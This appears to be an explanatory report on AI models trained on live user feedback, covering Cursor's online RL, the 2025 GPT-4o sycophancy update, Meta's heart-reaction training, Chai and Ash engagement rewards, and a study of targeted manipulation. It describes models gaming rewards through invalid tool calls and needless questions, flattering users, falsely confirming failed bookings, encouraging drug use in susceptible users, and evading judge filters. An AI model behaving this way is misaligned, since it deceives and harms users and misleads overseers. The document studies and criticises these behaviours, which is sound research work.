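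OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) says that users give dots goals and define what dots can do on their own. It also lists custom rules and a separate check before dots act. Ortiz (2026) reports in *Dots opens up* that users in the US can also complete purchases through a feature called Wallet, which requires their approval, and that dots can sign in to websites through a password manager.

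Learning from feedback could mean writing notes, as in MAPLE, or training the model. Notes affect one user, while new weights can affect everyone. OpenAI's *Security & privacy* says individual users decide whether OpenAI may use their data for training, and that they can delete their memories. To the extent that this general policy for individual accounts covers the work of dots, users control the setting that determines whether their use feeds back into the weights. OpenAI also learns from use in a less automatic way. Sam Altman, its chief executive, told Ortiz that launching to a small group first would help the company learn how people use dots.

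TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026) presents Dots as a rival to Muse, Meta's agent. Meta's social networks give it an unusual way to observe users. Jain and colleagues note that its earlier Meta AI app already tailored answers using data from Facebook and Instagram. The loop around Muse depends on how much of that data Muse can use, what it may do without being asked, and whether people's use of it trains later models.

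### Where a goal could come from

Memory gives a chat assistant observations of its user, but a record such as "prefers lentils to salad" doesn't determine which reply is better. An assistant could use that record to suggest meals Alice already likes, try to broaden her taste, or sell her lentils. In Lu and colleagues' mathematics, the belief gives the probability of each user state, and a separate loss function measures how badly an answer would serve a user in that state. The loss function has to come from a source other than memory.

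An instruction can give the assistant an aim. Bensal and colleagues gave models the same chat histories with two different prompts. Sycophancy on moral questions was 12.6% with a minimal prompt and 21.4% with the prompt that normally introduces memories. An operator could also write a more explicit aim into the system prompt, such as keeping users subscribed, and the model could use everything in memory to pursue it.

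With dots, the instruction often comes from the user. A dot can reach a goal such as a lower internet bill without changing anyone's mind. But if the user must approve switching to a new offer, the user's opinion lies on the path between the dot's message and the goal. Under the path test for control incentives, the dot may then have an incentive to influence that opinion, because a one-sided summary of the offer might win approval more often than a balanced one. The approval step still protects the user from unwanted purchases, but it works best when the user can check the offer independently.

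Training can also leave a model with a disposition that acts like a goal, such as a tendency to affirm the user. The five models in Jain and colleagues' study excused the user in 30% to 73% of answers when given no information about the user. One likely source of this tendency is training on human ratings, since people tend to prefer answers that affirm them. Memory gives such a model more to agree with. In its review of the 2025 GPT-4o update, OpenAI said memory could worsen sycophancy in some cases.

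A chat assistant comes closest to a closed loop when its memory stores a measure of success. The simplest form of learning in MAPLE is replay, in which the system saves interactions that went well and imitates them when a similar question comes up. This requires some signal of which interactions went well, which could be a thumbs-up, a longer conversation or a return visit.

Suppose Alice's assistant keeps notes recording that reminders about vegetables ended the conversation, while reassurance brought her back the next day. The assistant retrieves the notes and reassures her again. If she gradually stops caring about her diet, reassurance brings her back more often, and the notes record that too. This is preference shaping, even though the model's weights stay fixed. The optimization horizon is as long as the period over which the notes connect an answer to its result, so her return the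 next day counts even if the model's training scored only single replies.

The notes create an optimization loop only if the model tries to repeat what worked, whether because of an instruction or its training. In the essay experiment, Pan and colleagues supplied both the scores and the instruction to improve, and the scores rose within five rounds. A memory that stores results would let the same process continue across months of conversations with one person.

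## What have deployed models learned from live user feedback?

Live feedback can also train the model itself, changing the weights that all its users share. Developers have tried this with coding tools, general assistants and companion chatbots. Some models performed better as a result, and some learned to get approval in ways nobody intended.

### Cursor's five-hour cycle

Cursor makes a code editor with AI models built in. It first used live feedback to train Tab, a model that predicts a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified version of the reward: 0.75 for a suggestion that the programmer accepts, −0.25 for one that the programmer rejects, and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, showing a suggestion earns on average

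0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

The model should therefore make a suggestion only when p is above 25%. The trained model made 21% fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. These changes nearly cancel out (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so programmers accepted about as many suggestions per request as before and had fewer bad ones to ignore.

In March 2026 Cursor described a similar method for Composer, a model that carries out whole coding tasks by reading files, editing them and running commands. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, set out the cycle:

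1. The editor records how users respond to the current version of the model, and Cursor turns billions of tokens of these interactions into rewards.
2. The training system calculates how to adjust all the model's weights and applies the changes.
3. Cursor runs the new version on its test suites, which include tasks from its own engineers' coding sessions, to check that it hasn't become worse.
4. If the results are good, Cursor releases the new version to users and collects their responses to it.

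The cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions in a day. Speed matters because the rewards are noisy and reflect the behaviour of the version in use when they were collected. Training on older data would be more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it still helps.

Cursor does most of Composer's training in simulated coding environments. Jackson and colleagues say that simulating the computer is much easier than simulating the person who directs the model, and live feedback removes the need to simulate that person. In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, training on live feedback raised the share of the model's edits that stayed in the codebase by 2.28% and reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13%. The new version was also 10.3% faster, which may explain some of the drop in complaints.

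### Two ways to avoid a bad score

Composer also learned to exploit its reward. To read a file or run a command, it has to make a tool call, a request in a set format. Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid tool calls, so the model learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because it then received no negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as negative examples.

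The other exploit was harder to recognize. Part of the reward came from the edits that the model made, so it received no penalty for code that it didn't write. It began asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. A question is often the right response to an ambiguous request, but because of a quirk, the reward never penalized the model for asking more. Jackson and colleagues noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward. They say the editing rate would otherwise have dropped steeply.

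Both exploits follow the same incentive as Tab's reward, in which doing nothing scores zero and is therefore better than risking a likely penalty. Tab was right to show no suggestion when it would probably be wrong, but when Composer avoided the penalty, it left the user with unfinished work.

Simulated training can produce odd behaviour too. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that started leaving long chains of reasoning in code comments, or doing everything through the terminal. Cursor sometimes added rewards to correct these habits.

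### The GPT-4o update

Someone who asks ChatGPT whether to confront a relative can't test the answer the way a programmer can test code by running it, and may rate the answer by how it feels to read.

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of ChatGPT's models, over 24–25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

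The update combined several changes, including memory changes and fresher data, that had each looked beneficial when OpenAI tested them separately. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the existing mix of rewards for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

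Suppose the primary reward scores an honest answer one point above a flattering one, while user ratings score the flattering answer two points higher. If the primary reward has 90% of the weight and user ratings have 10%, the honest answer scores higher overall by 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. If the primary reward's share falls to 60%, the flattering answer scores higher by 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2, so training now rewards flattery even though neither signal has changed.

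OpenAI's automated tests of the GPT-4o update generally looked good, and the small group of users in an A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but their concerns were mostly about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but its release process had no test for it. Despite the testers' concerns, OpenAI released the update because users had responded well, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

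The A/B test was a poor check on the new reward because both depended on whether people liked the answers. If ratings had made the model more flattering, it would tend to score well on a test that counted ratings.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded from early usage and internal signals, including user feedback, that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

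OpenAI then promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour, such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality, as reasons to block a release even when A/B tests look good. It said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, improve its other tests, and give more weight to hands-on testing. It also promised to release some updates first to volunteers for feedback, and to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations. These commitments mostly concern the decision to release a model, and none of them removes user ratings from training.

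OpenAI changed several things at once, so the episode can't show how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment.

### Training for hearts

In a more controlled test of an approval signal, Meta trained models for its Meta AI chatbot on "Love" reactions, the heart emoji that a user can attach to a reply (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*). About one reply in a thousand receives a heart. The researchers chose hearts partly because they were associated with retention. When the share of first-day replies that a new user hearted was ten percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher. The same difference in thumbs-up ratings was associated with 5% higher odds.

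Researchers trained a reward model on a million examples from real conversations to predict whether a reply would get a heart. They then trained three versions of the chatbot that differed only in the weight given to predicted hearts. All three gave helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and safety a weight of 0.3.

| Version | Weight on hearts | Change in heart rate | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
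|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| Moderate | 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The heart rates come from a live test in which each version answered about a million prompts. The aggressive version received 128 hearts per 100,000 replies, compared with 100 for the baseline. The moderate version's gain is less certain, with a 95% confidence interval from under 1% to about 19%. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent even though one person may send many.

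Replies became more cheerful but hardly changed in length. Hearts increased most in role-playing, relationship support, and casual chat or companionship.

The models also learned to end conversations. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. One high-scoring reply to a user's greeting said that it had been nice chatting and wished them a wonderful day. The aggressive version sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to a user who was typing gibberish. People often give a heart to the last message of a pleasant conversation, and in the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The reward model learned this correlation, so the chatbot got higher scores for saying goodbye. The training scored single replies, so ending a conversation early did not lower the model's score.

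The reward model predicted approval very well. Across ten earlier chatbot versions, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with how often live users pressed the heart. But Han and colleagues found that it was poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones. Better predictions of who will press the heart don't solve that problem, because users may press it for a wrong answer.

### Keeping the conversation going

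An earlier experiment rewarded replies that kept people talking. In 2023 Chai Research, whose app offers chatbots that act as friends, mentors or fictional characters, trained a reward model on its users' behaviour. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* explains that the chatbot typically wrote four candidate replies, and the reward model chose which one to show. Selecting replies this way increased average conversation length by as much as 70% without changing the chatbot's weights.

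A 30-day test compared three reward models, each with its own group of new users, against the same chatbot without a filter:

| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in retention at day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user will continue the conversation | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user will not ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The filter that produced the longest conversations had the worst retention, so a company that judged the filters by conversation length would have kept it. The researchers planned to close the loop further with a "fly-wheel" that would use new conversations to retrain the reward model and then the chatbot.

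Meta was more cautious with its social chat characters. Nie and colleagues trained models to predict several user reactions, including whether someone would reply within ten minutes, but found the signals noisy even after extensive filtering. They used only two, continued conversation and thumbs-up, to help select training examples, and took their main reward from trained annotators. They consider reinforcement learning on such user signals an open research problem.

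Ash, a mental-health chatbot made by Slingshot AI, is optimized over a longer horizon. In *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*, Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict what real users would do after each reply, including whether they would agree, gain an insight, abandon the session or come back within a certain number of days. A weighted sum of these predictions gives each possible reply a score, so a reply can score higher if the user is predicted to return days later. The researchers then trained the chatbot to prefer high-scoring replies.

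In a three-week live test with about 6,700 users in each group, the share of users who returned the next day rose by 2.15 percentage points, and the share who returned on the seventh day rose by 2.60 points.

Before this test, Zhu and colleagues tried different rewards on simulated users. Rewarding agreement alone achieved 95% of the full mixture's gain in predicted retention. The simulated users also expressed less distress, but their messages became shorter, and the researchers concluded that the users were disclosing less rather than feeling better. A reward for long messages had the opposite effect and drew out rumination.

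With real users, the full mixture increased agreement, appreciation, positive feelings and signs of insight. The reward included these behaviours, so the increases aren't independent evidence that users' mental health improved. The researchers did not measure symptoms in the test because a depression questionnaire is hard to administer at that scale. They cite other work on Ash that associates greater use with improvement, and acknowledge that a company that wanted only engagement could use the same method.

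### Learning from corrections

A user's correction shows what they wanted, not only that they disliked the answer. *Echo* (Dong, Liang et al., 2026) uses corrections to train the code-completion model in Tencent's CodeBuddy. When the model makes a suggestion, the system records the code before and after the cursor. Once the programmer has finished with that part of the file, the system extracts the code that is now between those two passages. Another language model trims this code to the length of a useful suggestion, and the completion model learns to write the trimmed version.

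Over five months, the share of AI suggestions accepted by Tencent Cloud's programmers rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. The AI-written share of their code rose less, from 35.2% to 38.3%. Acceptance also rose among users outside the company, from 25.0% to 37.6%. The researchers kept improving their methods throughout, so these comparisons over time don't isolate the effect of any one change.

Even this system stopped making useful suggestions when the right completion was to write nothing in too many of its training examples. The researchers settled on about one empty example for every ten others.

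Dong and colleagues warn that a programmer's final code may be a temporary workaround, and that many creative or subjective tasks have no single correct result. Programmers may also accept mediocre code because it is already on the screen, and the model would then learn from its own suggestion as though it were the user's considered choice.

Ordinary conversations also contain corrections, and *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) describes a method that learns from users' follow-up messages without a separate reward. If a user replies that an answer was too long, for example, training shifts the model's original answer towards the one it would give after seeing the complaint. Training on real conversations from a collection called WildChat improved the models' results on standard tests of alignment and instruction following. However, if a model gives in when a user wrongly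 disputes a correct answer, this method could teach it to give the wrong answer from the start.

*Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (Dong, Ye and colleagues, 2026) updates a model's weights using lessons from its own experience. The model writes down lessons from its past attempts at a task, is trained to act as though those notes were in its input, and then gathers more experience. In one game, its success rate rose over three rounds while its answers shrank to about 70% of their original length. The paper tests the method only on two text games. These give clearer feedback than people usually do, because they show whether a move hit a wall, fell into a hole or reached the goal.

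### When polite users teach failure

*Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, November 2026) examined what happens when a model learns from reactions every night for weeks. A small language model worked for a simulated user by day and trained at night on the attempts a judge accepted as successes. The study covered 127 runs of up to a year, most in a simulated online shop where the model's score depended on how well its purchases matched the requests.

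When the judge was given the true outcome, the model's score rose from 13 to 62 out of 100 within a week and then held steady. When the model acted as its own judge, its score reached 55 by the seventh day but fell to 27 by the fourteenth. In year-long runs where the model also received the user's comments before judging, its final score averaged 5.

Kongsilp then had a separate model, which didn't change during the run, judge each attempt by the user's reaction. One version of this judge wrongly counted polite thanks as success. In one example, the model bought nothing, and the user thanked it warmly for trying and left. In three of the five runs with this judge, the model almost stopped buying anything after the first night.

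An improved judge first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. Clear verdicts were rare, so each model had only about two lessons a day. Four of the judge's five runs stayed near the ideal result for two weeks, with scores of 53 to 60. By day 60 their scores had dropped to between 9 and 22, although at most 10% of their lessons came from failed attempts. Kongsilp does not know why the scores dropped.

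Reading users' reactions correctly wasn't enough when users didn't know the outcome. In a customer-service simulation, customers couldn't see whether the agent had made the right changes in the company's database, so they sincerely thanked it for failures. Of the conversations that the judge accepted, 80% had failed. The larger of the two models tested fell from completing 23% of tasks to 4%. A comparison model that learned only from true successes also declined, to 13%, so misplaced thanks were not the only problem.

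These were very small models with simulated users, and most of what they learned in the shop was to complete a purchase. They also had no equivalent of the tests Cursor runs before each release, which could have stopped a collapsed version from reaching the user the next morning.

### Signals, delays and individual users

The systems differ in what they measure and how soon a reaction can affect the next version:

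| System | Signal | When the signal arrives | Time between updates | What adapts to an individual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor Tab | Accepted and rejected suggestions | Almost at once | 1.5 to 2 hours | Shared weights, current code |
| Cursor Composer | Users' responses to its work | Usually within an hour | About 5 hours | Shared weights, current task |
| GPT-4o update | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down, among other rewards | When a user rates a reply | Months between major updates | Shared weights, conversation and memory |
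| Meta AI | Predicted hearts, trained on real ones | When a user reacts to a reply | A single experiment | Shared weights, conversation |
| Chai | Continued conversation, requests for another reply | Within the next few messages | A single experiment with fixed chatbot weights | Shared filter, conversation |
| Ash | Many behaviours, including return visits | From the next message to days later | A single deployment | Shared weights, conversation history |
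| Echo | The code that the programmer leaves in place | When the programmer moves on | Repeated training over five months | Shared weights, current code |
| Kongsilp's simulation | The judge's reading of the user's reaction | After each attempt | Every night | Separate learned weights for each simulated user |

The deployed systems with fast update cycles learned from many users together, rather than training on one person and then influencing that same person. Cursor's Composer can change several times a day, but each programmer supplies only a tiny part of the data. Cursor is exploring versions for particular organizations, which would give each user's feedback more influence.

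A model that uses the same weights for everyone can still treat users differently, much as the algorithm in Chollet's essay applies what it learned from similar people. For example, it might learn from many users that reassurance works on those who sound anxious, and then reassure any new user who does.

### Do real users expose reward hacks?

Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that live training gives a model more to exploit, since every part of the system that turns behaviour into rewards may have a flaw. But they argue that exploits are also harder to get away with. Each attempted hack "essentially becomes a bug report" because real users have work to finish and are less forgiving, whereas a model that cheats in a simulation just gets a higher score.

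This argument is most convincing when users can check the result. A programmer who asks for a change and gets a broken tool call still needs the change. Even so, Cursor says that it caught the clarifying-question exploit through monitoring, and doesn't mention complaints from users. A reasonable question looks helpful to the person who receives it, and only the falling number of edits across many conversations showed that something was wrong. Users may also find a problem too late. A programmer may keep an edit for an hour and discover a serious bug in it a month later, long after the model was rewarded for it.

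Users may also adapt to a model's weaknesses. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) points out that a model can raise its average score by leading people towards easier requests, for example by offering a simple follow-up task. Suppose a model succeeds at 90% of easy tasks and 50% of hard ones. If users ask for both equally often, its success rate is 70%. If they learn to ask for hard tasks only a fifth of the time, it rises to 82%, although the model is no better at either. Complaints would probably fall too. The paper recommends measuring important types of request separately.

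Cursor's argument is weaker when users like the result. Users in OpenAI's A/B test gave no clear warning about the flattering model, and the thumbs-up ratings may have helped cause the problem. Wider use helped expose it within days, which partly supports Cursor's view. But OpenAI had to look beyond its favourable test results to see it, and the change was sudden and conspicuous. A similar change spread over dozens of small updates would be harder to notice.

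Jackson and colleagues' argument holds only on the condition that the reward captures what users want. Preference shaping can undermine the argument even when that condition is met. Once Alice comes to want reassurance more than good advice about her diet, a reward that perfectly tracks her wishes will favour reassurance, and she won't report this as a bug.

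## Does training on user feedback teach a model to manipulate?

The GPT-4o update combined too many changes for anyone to isolate the effect of user ratings. In *Targeted Manipulation and Deception Emerge when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained models on ratings from simulated users. The models learned to encourage drug use and to claim that failed bookings had succeeded. In one test, a model learned to give harmful answers only to the 2% of users who rewarded such answers. The researchers published a revised version, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, in 2025.

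### How the training worked

The main experiments used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to behave safely. Each round of training had four steps:

1. The model talks to simulated users, starting each conversation from a situation that it has not seen before.
2. Another language model takes the user's point of view and rates each reply from 1 to 10.
3. The best-rated sixteenth of the conversations become good examples and the worst-rated sixteenth become bad ones.
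4. Training makes the replies in the good examples more likely and those in the bad examples less likely. The updated model then starts the next round.

The training method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), needs only individual answers labelled good or bad, which is what thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons produce. Many other methods need two answers to the same question and a judgement about which is better.

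The score for a reply is an average over the possible ratings,

score = Σ k × P(k), summed from k = 1 to 10,

where P(k) is the probability that the rating model gives to rating k. If a small change of tone raises the chance of an 8 instead of a 7 from 50% to 60%, the score rises from 7.5 to 7.6. Differences this small can decide which conversations become good examples.

The researchers used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write about 128,000 opening situations in four settings:

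| Setting | Opening situations | Model replies per conversation | What earned a higher rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | 76,800 | 1 | Support for a harmful impulse, if the user was susceptible |
| Booking | 12,800 | 2 | Not mentioning an error |
| Advice on actions | 25,600 | 2 | The user's good mood after doing something risky |
| Political questions | 12,800 | 1 | Agreement with the user's ideology |

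### What the model learned

Before training, the model behaved well in almost every case, apart from some of its advice on actions. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training continued.

In one therapy conversation, a chef who had given up heroin asked whether to take a little before a food critic's visit, and the trained model called it a great idea. When a pharmacist with a gambling problem asked about taking medicine from work to sell, the model praised the plan and suggested how to keep anyone from noticing. On the most harmful therapy topics, the share of conversations with susceptible users that were harmful reached 100%.

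In the booking setting, the booking tool always returned an error that the user couldn't see, and users gave low ratings when the model admitted it. The model learned three ways to avoid admitting the error. Sometimes it claimed success. For example, it told a couple that they had a table for their anniversary although the restaurant's reservation system was down, and the couple would rate this false confirmation before they arrived at the restaurant. Other times it cast doubt on whether the user should book at all, or kept asking for details as though nothing had gone wrong.

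Simulated users in the advice setting were undecided about whether to do something risky. Another language model estimated how likely the user was to go ahead after reading the model's reply. Users who went ahead enjoyed it and tended to rate the rest of the conversation more highly. As with final reward, this favoured the user's judgement after they had changed. The trained model left out risks, and users went ahead much more often. For example, it told a transplant patient that missing one dose of their anti-rejection drug probably wouldn't make much difference.

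The model was already fairly sycophantic about politics and became more so. When a user asked whether change sometimes requires violence, it agreed and praised Stalin.

Williams and colleagues found that Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters could also learn to exploit user feedback. A different method, training Llama only on the best conversations, gave similar results, but more slowly and less reliably.

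The researchers call this behaviour "feedback gaming" because the model mostly exploits flaws in how people rate answers rather than changing what they value. By that standard, most of the therapy and political results are not preference shaping, since the users already wanted approval or agreement. The advice setting is closer to preference shaping because the model influences an undecided person's choice, and that choice raises the ratings the model later receives.

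### How one model singles out a few users

Because few people would reward a therapist for recommending heroin, the researchers mixed two kinds of user in the therapy conversations. Susceptible users rewarded the model for supporting a harmful impulse, while the others rewarded it for advising against the impulse. Before each message, the model received a memory profile that included the user's character traits.

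Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage them and behaved appropriately with the other 98%. In one comparison, a restaurant owner named Mateo asked for help because he kept shouting at his staff and his wife. The model offered to explore the causes of his anger if his profile described him as receptive to feedback about it, but told him to shout more often if the profile described him as believing the chatbot was infallible. The profiles were otherwise identical.

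A single set of weights produced both answers. If w stands for the weights, m for the user's memory profile and q for the message, the model draws its answer from

π_w(answer | m, q).

Training changes the shared weights w for everyone, but the model's answer still depends on m. The weights can therefore contain a rule that encourages users with certain traits and has no effect on anyone else. Williams and colleagues compare this rule to a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular cue is present, although no attacker put this one there.

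In *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, a talk about the experiments, Carroll (2024) concludes that a model can use any information it has about particular users to exploit their individual weaknesses. Hired labelers are less exposed because the model usually has no information about the person who will judge its answer, so it can learn only tricks that work on labelers in general.

A profile that calls someone gullible is an obvious cue, so the researchers tried others. In one test, the profiles differed only in that susceptible users liked red and the others liked blue. The model learned the harmful behaviour faster than it had with the gullible profiles, perhaps because the word "gullible" had made it more careful. Other tests had no memory profile, and users' opening messages differed only subtly or not at all. The model then had to identify susceptible users from their response to its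 first reply. It gave harmful answers in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of those with other users.

These follow-up tests used equal numbers of susceptible and other users, which makes targeting easier. Suppose a harmful answer gains g rating points with a susceptible user and loses l points with anyone else. If p is the chance that this user is susceptible, the harmful answer raises the expected rating when

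p × g > (1 − p) × l.

If g and l are equal, p must be above 50%. When half of all users are susceptible, any cue more common among them than among other users is enough. When only 2% are susceptible, the odds that a user is susceptible start at 1 to 49, so the cue must be more than 49 times as common among susceptible users as among the rest. The memory profiles in the 2% test provided such a cue. The experiments don't show that a model could pick out such a small group from subtle cues.

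In a post on the forum LessWrong about *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs*, the researchers argue that the number of susceptible users matters more than their share. A language model can learn about Paris even if Paris makes up much less than 5% of its training data. If 2% of users were susceptible on a service with 100 million users, that would be two million people.

### Why standard tests missed it

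Williams and colleagues gave the trained models two public tests for sycophancy and one for toxic language, all scored so that higher is worse. One sycophancy test measures how much a model's accuracy on quiz questions changes when the user suggests an answer. The other measures whether the model's feedback on an argument, poem or maths solution changes when the user claims to like the work or to have written it. The toxicity score is the probability that at least one of 25 attempts to complete a sentence is toxic.

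| Model | Sycophancy, quiz answers | Sycophancy, feedback | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Therapy talk, all users susceptible | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Therapy talk, 2% susceptible | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Therapy talk with added safety data | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| Booking | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Political questions | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| Advice on actions | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.10 |

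The model that targeted 2% of its users scored slightly better than the original, and the booking model's scores did not change. The harmful behaviour did carry over to new topics within a setting and sometimes to other settings. For example, the model trained to give advice on actions also lied about bookings. But a quiz question doesn't involve a craving, a failed booking or a profile of a susceptible user, so it doesn't trigger the behaviour.

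One reader of the LessWrong post suggested including each user's memory in the tests. The researchers expected this to find some of the harmful behaviour, but not all. Another option is to have a language model check answers to the kinds of message used in training. That worked when the harm was obvious, but only the developer has those messages, so an outside tester could not do this.

Reading the model's reasoning was not a reliable check either. Williams and colleagues asked trained models to write down their reasons before answering, which the models had not done during training. The models occasionally wrote that they were exploiting a user's weakness, but much more often they argued that the harmful advice was good for the user. In an extreme case, thousands of doctors were certain, according to the user's profile, that methamphetamine would kill this user, yet only one of 20 answers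 advised against taking it. The instructions pressed the model hard to explain its motives, and some of the explanations may be rationalizations, so they are weak evidence of intent, even in Carroll and colleagues' limited sense of the word.

### Safety data and judge filters

The researchers first tried adding safety training to every round, using two public collections of human judgements about harmful and harmless answers, HH-RLHF from Anthropic and PKU-SafeRLHF. This reduced harm slightly in some settings but did little overall, even when safety data made up 75% of the training examples. In therapy conversations, it improved the model's test scores, cutting sycophancy on quiz answers to less than half its original level, but the model still encouraged harmful acts. A developer who relied on those tests would have concluded that the model had become safer.

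The other remedy was to use GPT-4o-mini to filter out harmful conversations before training. The researchers tried a simple question about harm, a long list of principles, and a five-point scale on which they rejected any conversation scoring above 2. They also tried using the rejected conversations as bad examples. Filtering often reduced harm, but no version was clearly best, and combining the most promising ones brought no further gain.

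In the booking setting, the filter stopped the model from learning to falsely claim success, but the model learned to discourage people from booking instead. One user wanted a weekend pass to a film festival but worried that reading subtitles would be tiring. When the tool failed, the model didn't mention the error. It agreed that subtitles can be tiring and suggested trying a trailer or a shorter film first. This advice contained no obvious lie, so it would be harder for the user and the judge to object to. Carroll compares the process to "whack a mole", because removing one behaviour leaves the incentive that produced it.

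The filter failed for different reasons in different settings. In the booking and advice settings, the judge missed much of the subtler manipulation. It was given the hidden booking errors and instructions that listed concealing them as an example of deception, but this did not help much. In therapy talk and political questions, the judge removed most of the harmful conversations, but the model still learned to produce them.

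The researchers suspect that the model extrapolated from small differences among acceptable answers. Suppose a reply that warns against a craving gets the lowest rating, one that sympathizes with it gets a higher rating, and one that says "only you can decide" gets the highest. A judge might accept all three, but a model that extends the pattern will end up encouraging the user to give in. If this explanation is right, a developer can't solve the problem just by removing every harmful example.

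### Was the result built in?

The researchers built the flaws into the feedback. In the booking setting, they told the rating model that the user didn't like errors. For susceptible users with a spending problem, they told it that the user wanted the chatbot to approve of overspending. The reward for harm is therefore an assumption, as it is in Kasirzadeh and Evans' simulated recommender.

Whether the model could find that reward was less certain. Its initial safety training opposed the best-rated behaviour, and it could discover better-rated replies only through random variation in its output. It also had to learn which users to target, and in the booking setting it found a way past the judge. These results show more about what training can do than the harmful answers alone.

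Other parts of the design limit what the experiment can establish about deployed systems:

- **Feedback.** Every conversation received a detailed score, and the extremes became labels. Real ratings, such as the hearts on Meta's chatbot, are scarce and noisy.
- **Circumstances.** The booking tool failed every time, and simulated users consistently enjoyed the risky actions they took.
- **Length.** The conversations had one or two model replies. The researchers tried up to ten, but training became unstable and harm did not increase significantly. The experiment therefore doesn't test slow influence over weeks or months.
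- **Model.** An 8-billion-parameter model from 2024 is far behind current assistants. A stronger model might hold on to its safety training better, or it might be better at recognizing susceptible users.

Williams and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits. They say they wanted to show that such behaviour can emerge in plausible situations, and that only experiments in real use could measure how common it is. Repeatedly deploying such models to real people would be expensive and could be unethical. They also argue that imperfect feedback causes the manipulation, so better training methods should make the manipulation more effective.

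The researchers' main defence is that only a small minority of users needs to resemble the simulated ones, and they give several reasons to expect such a minority. Some people reward agreement, some rate an answer before its harm appears, some can't see what the model did, and some may deliberately reward bad behaviour. The researchers also cite a concurrent study by Wen and colleagues, in which standard training on human feedback led models to mislead real people who were judging the models' answers to factual and coding questions.

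This defence is strongest for the booking result, because even a careful user can't penalize an error that the software hides, as in Kongsilp's customer-service simulation. The therapy result depends more on how many real people would reward such answers, and on whether their profiles or messages distinguish them from other users.

The researchers also cite two widely reported cases in which chatbots encouraged vulnerable people to do serious harm. Both happened on platforms known to optimize for forms of user feedback, one of them Chai's. The researchers say the Chai chatbot's replies look consistent with their results and could have come from its engagement training. But two cases cannot establish that the training was the cause, because a chatbot can produce such replies for other reasons.

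### Later work

Two later studies relate to parts of this result. El and Zou's *Moloch's Bargain* (2025) examines misalignment that emerges when language models compete for audiences. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) is about measuring and detecting manipulation that targets the vulnerabilities of AI assistant users.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) tests models on real people in the United States, the United Kingdom and India. It distinguishes a model's propensity to use manipulative tactics from the tactics' efficacy, or how much they change what people believe or do. Williams and colleagues measured propensity by scoring the models' answers, but they simulated any effect on users.

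Another study with people raises doubts about how precisely a model could target them. In *Measuring Models Manipulation*, researchers instructed models to manipulate users and then asked models to estimate how much each user's beliefs had changed. Without personal information, the estimates correlated with the actual changes at 0.436 for GPT-4o, the most accurate model, and 0.362 for DeepSeek-V3.1, the least accurate. Adding personal information did not consistently help. Real profiles may therefore reveal susceptibility much less clearly than the traits in the simulation did. Manipulation detectors' output did not correlate with the changes in belief either, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to filter training data with a judge.

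Training on real users' feedback has produced milder forms of gaming. For example, Meta's chatbot said goodbye early, and Cursor's coding model asked unnecessary questions. Meta's results were averages, which can hide targeting. If harmful answers rose from 0% to 100% among 2% of users, the overall rate would rise by only two percentage points. A company would be more likely to notice targeting if it sent the same message with different user profiles and compared the answers.

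## How far do these systems change real people?

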